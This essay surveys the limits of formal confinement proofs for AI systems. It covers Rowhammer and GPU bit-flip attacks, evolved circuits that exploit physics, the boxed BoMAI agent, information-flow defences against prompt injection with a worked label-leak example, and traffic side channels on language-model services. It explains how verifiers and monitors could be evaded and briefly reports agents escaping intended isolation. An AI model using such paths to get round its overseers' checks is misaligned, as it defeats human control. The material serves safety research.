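| Processor | Accesses per second | Flips from 0 to 1 | Flips from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 11.6 million | 7,992 | 8,125 |
| Intel Ivy Bridge | 11.7 million | 10,273 | 10,449 |
| Intel Haswell | 12.3 million | 11,404 | 11,467 |
| AMD Piledriver | 6.1 million | 47 | 12 |

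At the instruction-set level, reading memory changes nothing in memory, and writing changes only the address written to. These two rules make it easy to prove that a program restricted to its own memory does not change another program's data. Rowhammer violates both rules. In a Rowhammer attack, A is the sequence of reads, Z is the other program's data, and U is the charge in the cells, which the instruction set represents only as zeros and ones.

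Memory manufacturers had dealt with this kind of disturbance since the first commercial DRAM chip, and Intel had filed patent applications about repeated row accesses in 2012. Software models omitted the path even though engineers working at a lower level knew about it. Kim and colleagues were not certain how the voltage on one row drains its neighbours, and offered three hypotheses. Neither their experiments nor later attacks depended on the answer.

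seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* mentions a cosmic ray that randomly changes memory as an event that the kernel's proofs do not cover. Rowhammer has a similar effect on memory, but a program can cause it deliberately. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used it to flip bits in page-table entries, the records that determine which physical memory a program may use. An altered entry can give a program access to memory that belongs to the operating system.

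Their other exploit escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that checks a program's machine code before running it, by flipping bits in the code after the check. A verifier that approves an AI system's output has the same weakness if the output can change in memory between approval and use.

### Newer memory and graphics processors

Manufacturers responded with circuits inside the memory chip that try to detect a hammered row and restore its neighbours early. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how these circuits behave in DDR5, the current generation of PC memory. They found a few moments, spread over many refresh intervals, when the circuits miss an attack. The attacking program must therefore stay synchronized with thousands of refresh operations, and it corrects its timing whenever it detects that it has missed one.

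The attack flipped bits in all 15 of the DDR5 modules that Marazzi and colleagues tested. On an ordinary desktop system with default settings, it gained full control in as little as 109 seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, all 15 modules came from SK Hynix and the tests used one AMD platform. The result therefore does not show how other manufacturers' modules would fare. The researchers concluded that future memory needs a more principled defence, such as counters that record how often each row opens.

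Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports tests on three Nvidia processors. In the A6000, eight bits flipped across four banks of memory, with at least one in every bank. The A100 and the RTX 3080 showed no flips. The attack used the flips in the A6000 to alter the weights of a machine-learning model and reduce its accuracy. *GPUThor* (2026) describes later attacks. One altered the graphics processor's page tables and then took control of the whole system, and another produced 34 times as many flips as the original attack.

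These attacks produced only tens of bit flips per bank, and error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips, was enough to stop them. *GPUThor* presents a more effective access pattern for attacking graphics processors with error correction switched on.

### Leaks and influences compared

Unlike a leak, which does no harm until somebody measures it, an influence can do harm without an observer. The incubator shuts down even if nobody is interested in the schedule. Buckley and colleagues leave out physical channels because exploiting them usually takes access to the machine. That reason therefore does not apply to a protected process that always sits next to the computer.

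In another respect, influences are easier to deal with than leaks. Someone attacking a chip can overcome noise by collecting more traces, and may later buy a better instrument, but an incubator doesn't become more sensitive in these ways. If it tolerates a change of 1.5 K, a change of 0.01 K leaves it running however often the change recurs, as long as the heat escapes in between. Engineers can therefore measure how sensitive a protected variable is and rely on that measurement as long as the equipment stays the same. They do have to consider effects that accumulate, since 139,000 reads of a memory row within 64 milliseconds can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even though a single read never does.

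Most disturbances that nobody steers are also harmless. A computer with 8 GB of memory stores about 69 billion bits. If 1,000 of them control what programs may do, a flip at a random position hits one of these about once in 69 million times. An attacker does far better because the flips occur at consistently predictable positions, as Mutlu and Kim explain in *RowHammer*. The attacker can find out which cells flip and then arrange for something important to occupy them. This takes detailed knowledge of the path, as the work on DDR5 shows.

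If an AI system produces its outputs without regard to the omitted path, the danger is therefore an accident, like the overheated incubator. Accidents can be serious, but engineers have long experience estimating how often they occur.

Choosing among many outputs can change the odds. Suppose one verified output in 10,000 affects Z through an omitted variable. An output picked at random does so with a probability of 0.01%. Now suppose the AI system generates *n* candidates, all of which pass the verifier, and keeps the one with the highest score. If outputs that affect Z score higher than the rest, the probability that the winner is one of them is

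1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is 63% for 10,000 candidates and over 99% for 50,000. If the effect on Z has no bearing on the score, the probability stays at 0.01%.

A score calculated from the world model gives no advantage to such outputs. The model predicts the same result for two schedules that differ only in the heat they produce, so both get the same score. The advantage appears when the score comes from real-world measurements, because these can reflect effects the model leaves out.

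An AI system could also exploit an omitted path without such feedback if it knew physics that the world model leaves out and had an aim the path would serve. Published research describes several paths in detail, so a system trained on it would not have to discover them. A system with both the knowledge and the aim would be in the position of Lampson's service, and the verifier should treat it as a covert sender.

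Even then, the comparison with covert channels is imperfect, because a covert channel has a receiver that uses a shared code to decode faint signals. An incubator does no decoding, so the sender has to produce an effect large enough to matter by itself. Very faint signals would matter only if the protected variable depended on another AI system, which might cooperate.

### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

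A search algorithm that contains no model of physics can still find designs that exploit unmodeled physical effects. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm started with 50 random configurations of a 10 × 10 block of cells on an FPGA. It loaded each configuration onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the average output voltage during each tone. Configurations that separated the two frequencies better had more offspring in the next generation, and these offspring were randomly altered.

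The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones. Many people thought the task impossible under these conditions, and none of the first 50 configurations showed any ability at it. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, and took two to three weeks.

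To find the cells that mattered, Thompson then held one cell's output at a constant 0 or 1, tested the circuit, kept the change if performance did not suffer, and repeated the process with other cells. He could not do this to the last 32 cells without hurting performance. Some of these cells had no connected path to the circuit's output. One of them produced a result that no other cell used, yet holding that result constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. He suspected that the unconnected cells affected the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

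Fixing a cell's output is the kind of intervention that do(A = *a*) describes. The circuit diagram shows no path from these cells to the output, so one could validly prove from the diagram that they cannot affect it, but Thompson's test on the chip showed that they do.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell described a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Their search was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One resulting circuit instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and used those. The search had, in effect, produced a radio receiver, because a received signal scored as well as a generated one.

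Neither search had a goal beyond its score or any representation of electromagnetism, so optimisation can exploit an omitted variable even when an AI system is not deceptive and cannot plan. How often this would happen with verified outputs is a separate question. Bird and Layzell identified three conditions behind their result: the search tested its circuits in a real environment, did not restrict components to roles that a designer had chosen, and used components that were sensitive to many physical influences. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way, an electrochemical device built by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask in the 1950s.

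An AI system meets the condition about real tests if, for example, it learns to write fast programs whose running times are measured on an actual machine, but not if its outputs are judged only within a world model. The condition about sensitivity holds less well for ordinary computers than for Thompson's circuit, because digital designers use a clock to let signals settle before anything reads them. This suppresses most of the effects his circuit used, though Rowhammer and Hertzbleed show that some sensitivity remains.

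Thompson's account also suggests that blind search needs a score that improves gradually. His earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the logic threshold. Scoring an incubator by whether it runs or shuts down would guide a search just as poorly, unless the score also included something that varies smoothly, such as the incubator's temperature.

The circuit the search found was fitted to particular conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C it was exposed to during evolution, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60 W bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations, which would take about seven hours at the same rate, restored perfect performance. A search that exploits an omitted path on one machine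 may therefore fail on another at first, but recover quickly if it gets new measurements.

### An agent in a sealed room

Steering makes many omitted paths dangerous, so one could try to give the AI system no reason to steer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent with this aim, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types in replies and rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards are zero.

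BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received every reward it is designed to maximize. Gaining power outside would not increase those rewards, so BoMAI has no incentive to seek it. No causal path leads from its actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode. Unlike the confinement property, this requirement allows the operator to leave and act on what BoMAI has written.

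BoMAI also has to believe that influencing the outside world is useless, but it learns its world model from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out that two models could fit everything it has seen. In one, the reward is what the operator types. In the other, it is the content of a certain memory cell in the computer, which has always matched what the operator types but which somebody outside might alter after the episode. If BoMAI used the second model, it would have a reason to manipulate the operator into getting the cell altered.

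Cohen and colleagues gave BoMAI a prior that penalises memory, to favour harmless models. Each world model may use ℓ cells of working memory to simulate what happens during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory is unlimited between episodes, so a model can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards without losing prior weight. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

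They call a world model benign if the quantity it predicts as reward does not depend on outside events that the actions of the same episode have caused. Their theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

A severe enough penalty on memory can bring the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is eventually benign as close to 1 as desired. The proof starts from the fact that this model eventually becomes accurate. If β is small enough, which makes the penalty severe, models that need more memory than the true one are very likely to be permanently ruled out. Every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, so only benign models remain.

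Cohen and colleagues call the last of these the Space Requirements Assumption. As preliminary evidence, they looked at successful programs for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks generally went with larger neural networks. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with two variables. For two tasks with 24 variables, it had 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables explains only part of the difference. They present the data as a sign that the assumption is testable and do not claim to have settled it.

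The theorem also doesn't specify when the safe period begins. For the time before it, the paper argues informally that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm is also impossible to run, because the set of models it considers has to include the true world. One way to ensure this is to include every computable world, which avoids omitted variables but requires endless computation. A world model that a verifier can use has to leave out most of the world.

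Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with BoMAI's computer, and they specify a formally verified operating system with no connection to the outside. In their theorem, BoMAI's only actions are the texts on the screen. On a real machine, computing a text also draws current and opens rows of memory, and a flipped bit, like those Rowhammer causes, could change a stored reward. The theorem doesn't cover any of these effects. It also doesn't rule out accidents outside the room. A benign BoMAI has no incentive to overheat a neighbouring incubator, but it has no incentive to avoid doing so either, so it could still overheat one by accident.

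An appendix describes how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes. There is a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes, and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields) surrounds the outer box. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. The operator enters text by interrupting laser beams.

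Lampson worked from a list of the channels he could think of. Cohen and colleagues instead start from the physical carriers of information and assume there are only four: vibrations and other waves in matter, pieces of matter, light, and gravitational waves. This list is short enough to check every item. For example, the operator cannot usefully signal by moving around in the path of neutrinos, because a typical person blocks about one neutrino every few years.

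The main difficulty is the solid support that holds up the inner box, because it conducts sound and heat. Cohen and colleagues propose weakening any vibrations in one part of the support and adding random noise in another, so that at most a chosen number of bits can get through in an episode. This works because the operator, who has only a body and clothes, can produce only a limited amount of energy. They leave open how to engineer the support.

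They conclude that such a room can hide the operator's behaviour. The argument gives no similar limit for the energy used by the computer, which is in the wall of the inner concrete box. The computer needs a power supply and some way to get rid of its heat. If a cable supplies the power from outside, the current in that cable will vary with what the computer is calculating.

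## Information-flow guarantees in language-model systems

BoMAI's sealed room isolates it from everything except one operator, but most AI agents are useful because they can reach other systems. These agents are language models that can call tools, such as programs that send email, search files or transfer money. Much of the text they read comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Since 2025, researchers have used information-flow rules to limit what such text can make an agent do.

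### Labels, plans and policies

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. The quarantined model reads the channel and extracts the address but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

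Someone who writes in the channel can trick the quarantined model into returning a false address, but cannot add a bank transfer, because the plan already exists. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter also blocks the false address. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel and has the same label, so the policy blocks the legitimate request too, unless the user approves the call.

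*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Its labels list the permitted readers of a value and mark it as trusted or untrusted. A value derived from two others keeps only the readers they have in common, and is untrusted if either of them is. FIDES does not trace how a language model uses its input, so the model's output gets the combined label of all its input. A single untrusted email in that input would make all later actions untrusted, so FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

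That is enough for forwarding an email. If the next step depends on the email's contents, the planning model can query a quarantined model that can only answer in a fixed form, for example yes or no to whether the email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives the email's author at most one bit of influence over the plan, which a policy may allow.

FIDES has two basic policies. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader. CaMeL's policies are written as separate code for the different tools. *SPA* (2026) points out that individually written policies can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on each policy being correct and complete.

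These rules restrict the influence of text from outsiders. Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trustworthy, whereas under the confinement property the AI system's own output is the untrusted source.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed without attacks. The last column shows the number of successful attacks in separate runs, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

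| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

On average across the four environments, the policies reduced the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks under the same policies. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Better models cannot recover every task, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

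*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo as of mid-2025. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks three times each with newer models. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. Sixteen tasks are few, and the 95% confidence intervals are more than 20 percentage points wide on either side. But Garby and colleagues also report a drop for the system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which enforces its rules through a programming language's type system. Policies reduced its completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

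The Randori agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules throughout. It can do this because its plans may endorse a value, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. The planning model decides on endorsements before it sees any untrusted data. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file demanded. The attacker had replaced the file, and no label can show that a payment request is fraudulent.

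Benchmark scores can also overstate the effect of labels, because some attacks would have failed without them. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the plan would never contain. Separating the plan from untrusted text is usually enough to stop these attacks. When the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, however, the privileged model wrote a loop that ran whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded with CaMeL's policies off.

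### Channels outside the labels

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It applies to any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, where *g* is the effect of those steps on stored data. If two sets of data *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public part, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must too. Because *g* is the same in both cases, the property doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if an agent calls a certain tool only when a confidential test result is positive, anyone who can see the call learns the result. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid calling any tool that may write public data after one that may read confidential data. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

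CaMeL has similar gaps. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks in it, one through indirect dependence on a secret and one through attacker-triggered errors. They also discussed timing. *PolicySniff* (2026) reports that CaMeL's strict mode addresses both leaks by also tracking which tests a step depends on, and that CaMeL's interpreter gives plans no access to a clock.

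Tallam and Miller describe a leak through the number of calls. If a plan fetches a harmless page *n* times and *n* is confidential, anyone who reads the page's access log can learn *n*, much as someone with a clock could learn the secret by timing the loop that always returned zero. They suggest limiting the number of rounds or combining the requests into one.

Tracking tests does not catch everything either. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses a pattern that goes back to Fenton in 1974. Let *h* be a secret bit:

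```
a = 1
b = 1
if h == 1:  a = 0
if a == 1:  b = 0
```

The interpreter labels a variable secret when the program changes it after a test on secret data. If *h* is 1, the program sets `a` to 0 and `a` becomes secret. The second test then fails, so `b` stays 1 and public. If *h* is 0, `a` stays unchanged and public, so the second test succeeds and the program sets `b` to 0 with a public label. In both cases `b` ends up equal to *h*, and the policy will let the agent send it to anyone. The leak occurs because the interpreter doesn't label a variable secret when a run skips the assignment to it.

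The standard remedy is to stop the program when it is about to change public data after a test on a secret. This program would stop at its third line if *h* is 1 and finish if *h* is 0, so an observer who sees whether it stopped still learns the bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run. In CaMeL, however, the loop that retries failed plans runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Repeated attempts can each test a different bit until the whole secret has leaked. CaMeL's developers knew about this loop and censor the error messages that pass through it, but they give no formal guarantee.

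Garby and colleagues put the retry loop inside the tracked program. Randori practises on artificial data until its plan works and only then uses real data. For every program in their language, LLMbda, they proved a form of noninterference that ignores whether a run finishes, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose two runs differ only in data the observer may not see. If both are certain to finish, the observer's results have the same probability distribution. Otherwise the statistical distance Δ between the two distributions satisfies

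Δ ≤ (*p* + *p*′)/2,

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the first and second run fail to finish. If one never fails and the other fails 2% of the time, Δ is at most 0.01.

For plans without endorsements, the guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the planning model, provided that the tools label their data correctly and check it before acting. This guarantee comes closer to confining an AI system than FIDES does. But the theorem assumes that the observer sees only the final conversation and result, not how long they took, and that all data sources are part of the program.

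Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) check a CaMeL plan before it runs, for example to ensure that no path disconnects a computer without prior approval. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a screen. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan, but can display a fake button that leads the agent into a dangerous branch the plan already contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, accepts this kind of influence and acknowledges that noninterference therefore fails. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the agent's network requests, but does not settle how to recognise when a valid request has a harmful effect.

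*PerMIT* (2026) presents machine-checked integrity theorems for an agent's long-term memory, using a model that assumes unlimited storage. On a real machine with a storage quota, an error message could reveal to the protected part of the agent how much material an attacker had stored, much as the free disk space revealed Ann's bit. The analysis rules this out only under a stated condition on deployment. It does not cover delays that an outsider could measure.

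### Leaks through encrypted traffic

Outsiders have already used side-channel measurements against language-model services. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS encrypts the text but adds only a constant to its length, so packet sizes reveal the lengths of the tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe a 2024 attack in which Weiss and colleagues gave the sequence of token lengths to a second language model, which reconstructed plausible sentences. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token. In the same year, Carlini and Nasr exploited the gaps between packets, which depend on the text because some services use techniques that generate predictable tokens faster. Two other groups showed that the total response time can reveal the language of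 a translation, and that an unusually fast reply can show that another user has sent a similar prompt, because the service has stored part of the computation.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing. They sent 28 models 100 different questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on these measurements and tested them on 20 phrasings the classifiers had not seen. The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every target conversation above all others. Guessing would score about 50%.

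| Model | Best score, sizes only | Best score, timing only | Best score overall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6 | 76.7 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 6.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 2.2 |

Seventeen of the 28 models scored at least 97%. For these, McDonald and Bar Or project that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They caution that this extrapolates from much smaller tests. For four models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% when the attacker wants to find half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would give that value, so the perfect projections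 probably mean that no false alarm occurred among roughly that many questions. At a true rate of one false alarm in 10,000, a test of that size would usually produce none, but the precision of an attacker who finds 20% of the target conversations would fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker in some ways. Each conversation was a single question, there was only one target topic, and the machine that sent the questions also recorded the traffic. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a longer conversation or several from the same user would give an attacker more traffic to analyse.

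McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, where they were less effective than on most models. Adding text of random length reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Fake packets typically double or triple the traffic. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. They judged that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but that better techniques could change this. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, an approach similar to constant-time code, would give stronger protection, but it uses more bandwidth and slows down replies.

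The researchers informed the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined to act or had not replied by November, when the paper appeared. All the scores for undefended models date from before these fixes.

None of these attacks requires measuring current, electromagnetic fields or sound. The number of tool calls, an error and a skipped assignment are events in software, and a more complete set of labels could cover them. Packet sizes come from the network protocol, and the gaps between packets depend largely on how a service generates and stores its answers. In 2026, laboratories also disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their intended isolation, but the agents did not use physical side channels.

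*PolicySniff* describes a leak closer to the hardware. The attacker runs a program on the same graphics processor as the agent's language model and measures how long that program's own calculations take. The times depend on which policy the language model has in its cache while it works on a fixed task. The attacker doesn't have to inject instructions or see any tool calls, so checking tool calls doesn't stop the leak.

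## Extending a confinement proof to what the world model omits

Checking an agent's tool calls does not stop information from leaking through the speed of a shared graphics processor. Similarly, a proof that uses a world model without heat or voltage does not rule out leaks through those channels. Researchers who want proofs about AI systems have suggested making the world model deliberately pessimistic, modelling the hardware, separating or shielding it, limiting how much information can get out, and monitoring the system as it runs. Critics doubt that these measures can together provide a guarantee, because they doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for a powerful AI system.

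### The dispute over world models

In his critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to base proofs on. He argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule, so he does not expect anyone to build a provably safe machine for synthesising DNA. Side channels strengthen his case because they leaked secrets even where the rules were known, as when Kocher and colleagues used known physics to read keys from the current of a smart card. A proof about a particular laboratory also needs facts about that laboratory, such as which machines share a housing, and these change when someone moves the equipment.

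Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and was offered co-authorship, but he does not believe the paper's core claims. He complains that advocates argue guarantees are feasible by citing closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, but argue they are important by citing current and near-future AI systems, most of which work outside such domains. He finds it absurd to claim that anyone can build sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful, and he wants to see a working demonstration instead of more papers.

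Another participant in this debate gave an example that involves only software. Suppose a verifier must show that a program will not harm any other computer. Somewhere on the internet, a server runs an old version of the MySQL database with an undiscovered bug that a certain sequence of ordinary, permitted requests would trigger. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact. The verifier could forbid all contact instead, but then the program would be useless. Physical effects are even harder to rule out, because there is no code to read.

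Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes part of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to add up to something broad. She also limits it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit does not exclude Rowhammer or Hertzbleed, because both have already been published.

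Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. Experience with seL4 supports this argument, because the project's list of assumptions shows which channels the proof leaves open, and researchers could measure some of those channels.

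They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. This would require an accurate model of the world, so if AI poses that danger, accurate models must be possible. But a planner and a verifier need different things from a model. An attacker who flips bits with Rowhammer has to understand only one path through one kind of memory chip, while a verifier has to account for every path. Thompson's search had no model of physics, yet it produced circuits that exploited physical effects.

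Finally, they point out that a world model can account for its own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, then a proof relative to the model justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real system. With ε = 1/100,000 and 10,000 steps, this is about 90%. However, somebody has to supply ε, and a value estimated from ordinary outputs will be too low if the AI system tends to select outputs for which the model is wrong.

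### Accurate but inexact models

Ammann's main answer to the critics is that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is accurate as long as the temperature does stay below 50, whatever its exact value. A proof that relies only on this bound holds for every temperature below 50.

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by relating each state of the real system to the abstract states that describe it. Leaving probabilities aside, if the real system can move from state *x* to state *x′*, and the abstract state *a* describes *x*, then the model must allow a move from *a* to some *a′* that describes *x′*. Every path the real system can take therefore has a matching path in the model, so if no path in the model leads to a state that describes an accident, the real system cannot have an accident.

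The proof of time protection overapproximates the addresses a program touches by covering every address it might access, without predicting which ones it will. This works because the instruction set gives every location in memory an address, so a set of all a domain's addresses covers all of its memory. Physical quantities have no such numbering, and an overapproximation can allow for unknown values of a variable only after someone has put that variable in the model.

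The definition of soundness takes the real system's set of states as given, so it does not help here. In practice this set comes from a more detailed model. If that model of the laboratory has no variable for the temperature of the aluminium housing, a proof that the abstract model is sound will still succeed. This is why the most ambitious version of the approach starts from the laws of physics.

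Adding the variable without knowing anything about it makes the model sound but useless. If the housing may reach any temperature whatever the computer does, the incubator could shut down under any schedule, so the verifier has to reject them all. A critic made the same point about software in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. To approve any code, the model has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown vulnerability. This probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has, and making the model conservative does not lower that requirement.

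Ammann's reply to Dickson about viruses suggests a way to handle what the world model omits. Every infection begins at the cell surface, because a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone. One could therefore model how each protein the virus produces interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a person, whatever the rest of the body does. The argument therefore does not require a list of everything a virus might do once inside. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too, and Ammann accepts that building defences on this idea is too hard at present.

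### Energy budgets and sealed boundaries

Confinement would need a boundary of the same kind. Any physical influence that could disturb an incubator carries energy, including sound, heat, radio waves and moving objects. A limit on the energy that can cross the boundary therefore also covers carriers nobody has thought of.

In the laboratory with the shared housing, the incubator shuts down if the housing gets more than 1.5 K warmer than usual, and the housing loses an extra 5 W for each kelvin of warming. Suppose the power supply limits the computer to 7 W above its usual consumption. The housing then warms by at most 7/5 = 1.4 K, regardless of which jobs the schedule contains and how long they run. The world model can then include the 7 W limit instead of the processors and their power consumption. A current limiter enforces this limit, and an inspector can check it.

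This works because disturbing the incubator takes a lot of heat, at least 13,500 J for a 10 kg aluminium housing. Much less energy would have the same effect if it reached a more sensitive place, such as the wire that resets the incubator's controller. An engineer would have to find out how much energy each sensitive part tolerates, and in which form. The result is another list, but it covers the parts of one incubator instead of everything an AI system's output might do, and it stays valid until somebody modifies the incubator.

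In the debate over Dickson's critique, one sceptic remarked that engineers lack good general methods for deriving high-level behaviour from physics, and that they mostly overengineer their systems so that effects they cannot model become too weak to matter. The sceptic meant this as an argument against formal verification, and it is a fair description of the current limiter. But a proof can assume the margin that overengineering provides once someone has tested it.

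An energy budget is much less effective at protecting secrets. A GPS receiver works with signals of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ W, and no practical limit on a 100 W computer would keep its emissions below that level at a nearby antenna. A budget also doesn't prevent Rowhammer, which needs only rapid reads of ordinary memory, so the memory that holds the verifier's verdict would still need its own protection.

### Models of the device and its attacker

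Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes extending the proofs to hardware. He argues that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels. Ruling out physical attacks requires a model of the physical device and a proof that no adversary in a specified class can succeed, which he says goes beyond today's common practice.

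He also wants to keep difficult questions out of the proof. For DNA synthesis, he assumes that a safety board draws up a list of permitted sequences. The proof then only has to show that nobody, including an AI system, can get the machine to make a sequence not on the list. It doesn't need Dickson's simulation of the human body, because the board takes responsibility for the biology. The proof is then about one machine, which engineers can take apart and measure.

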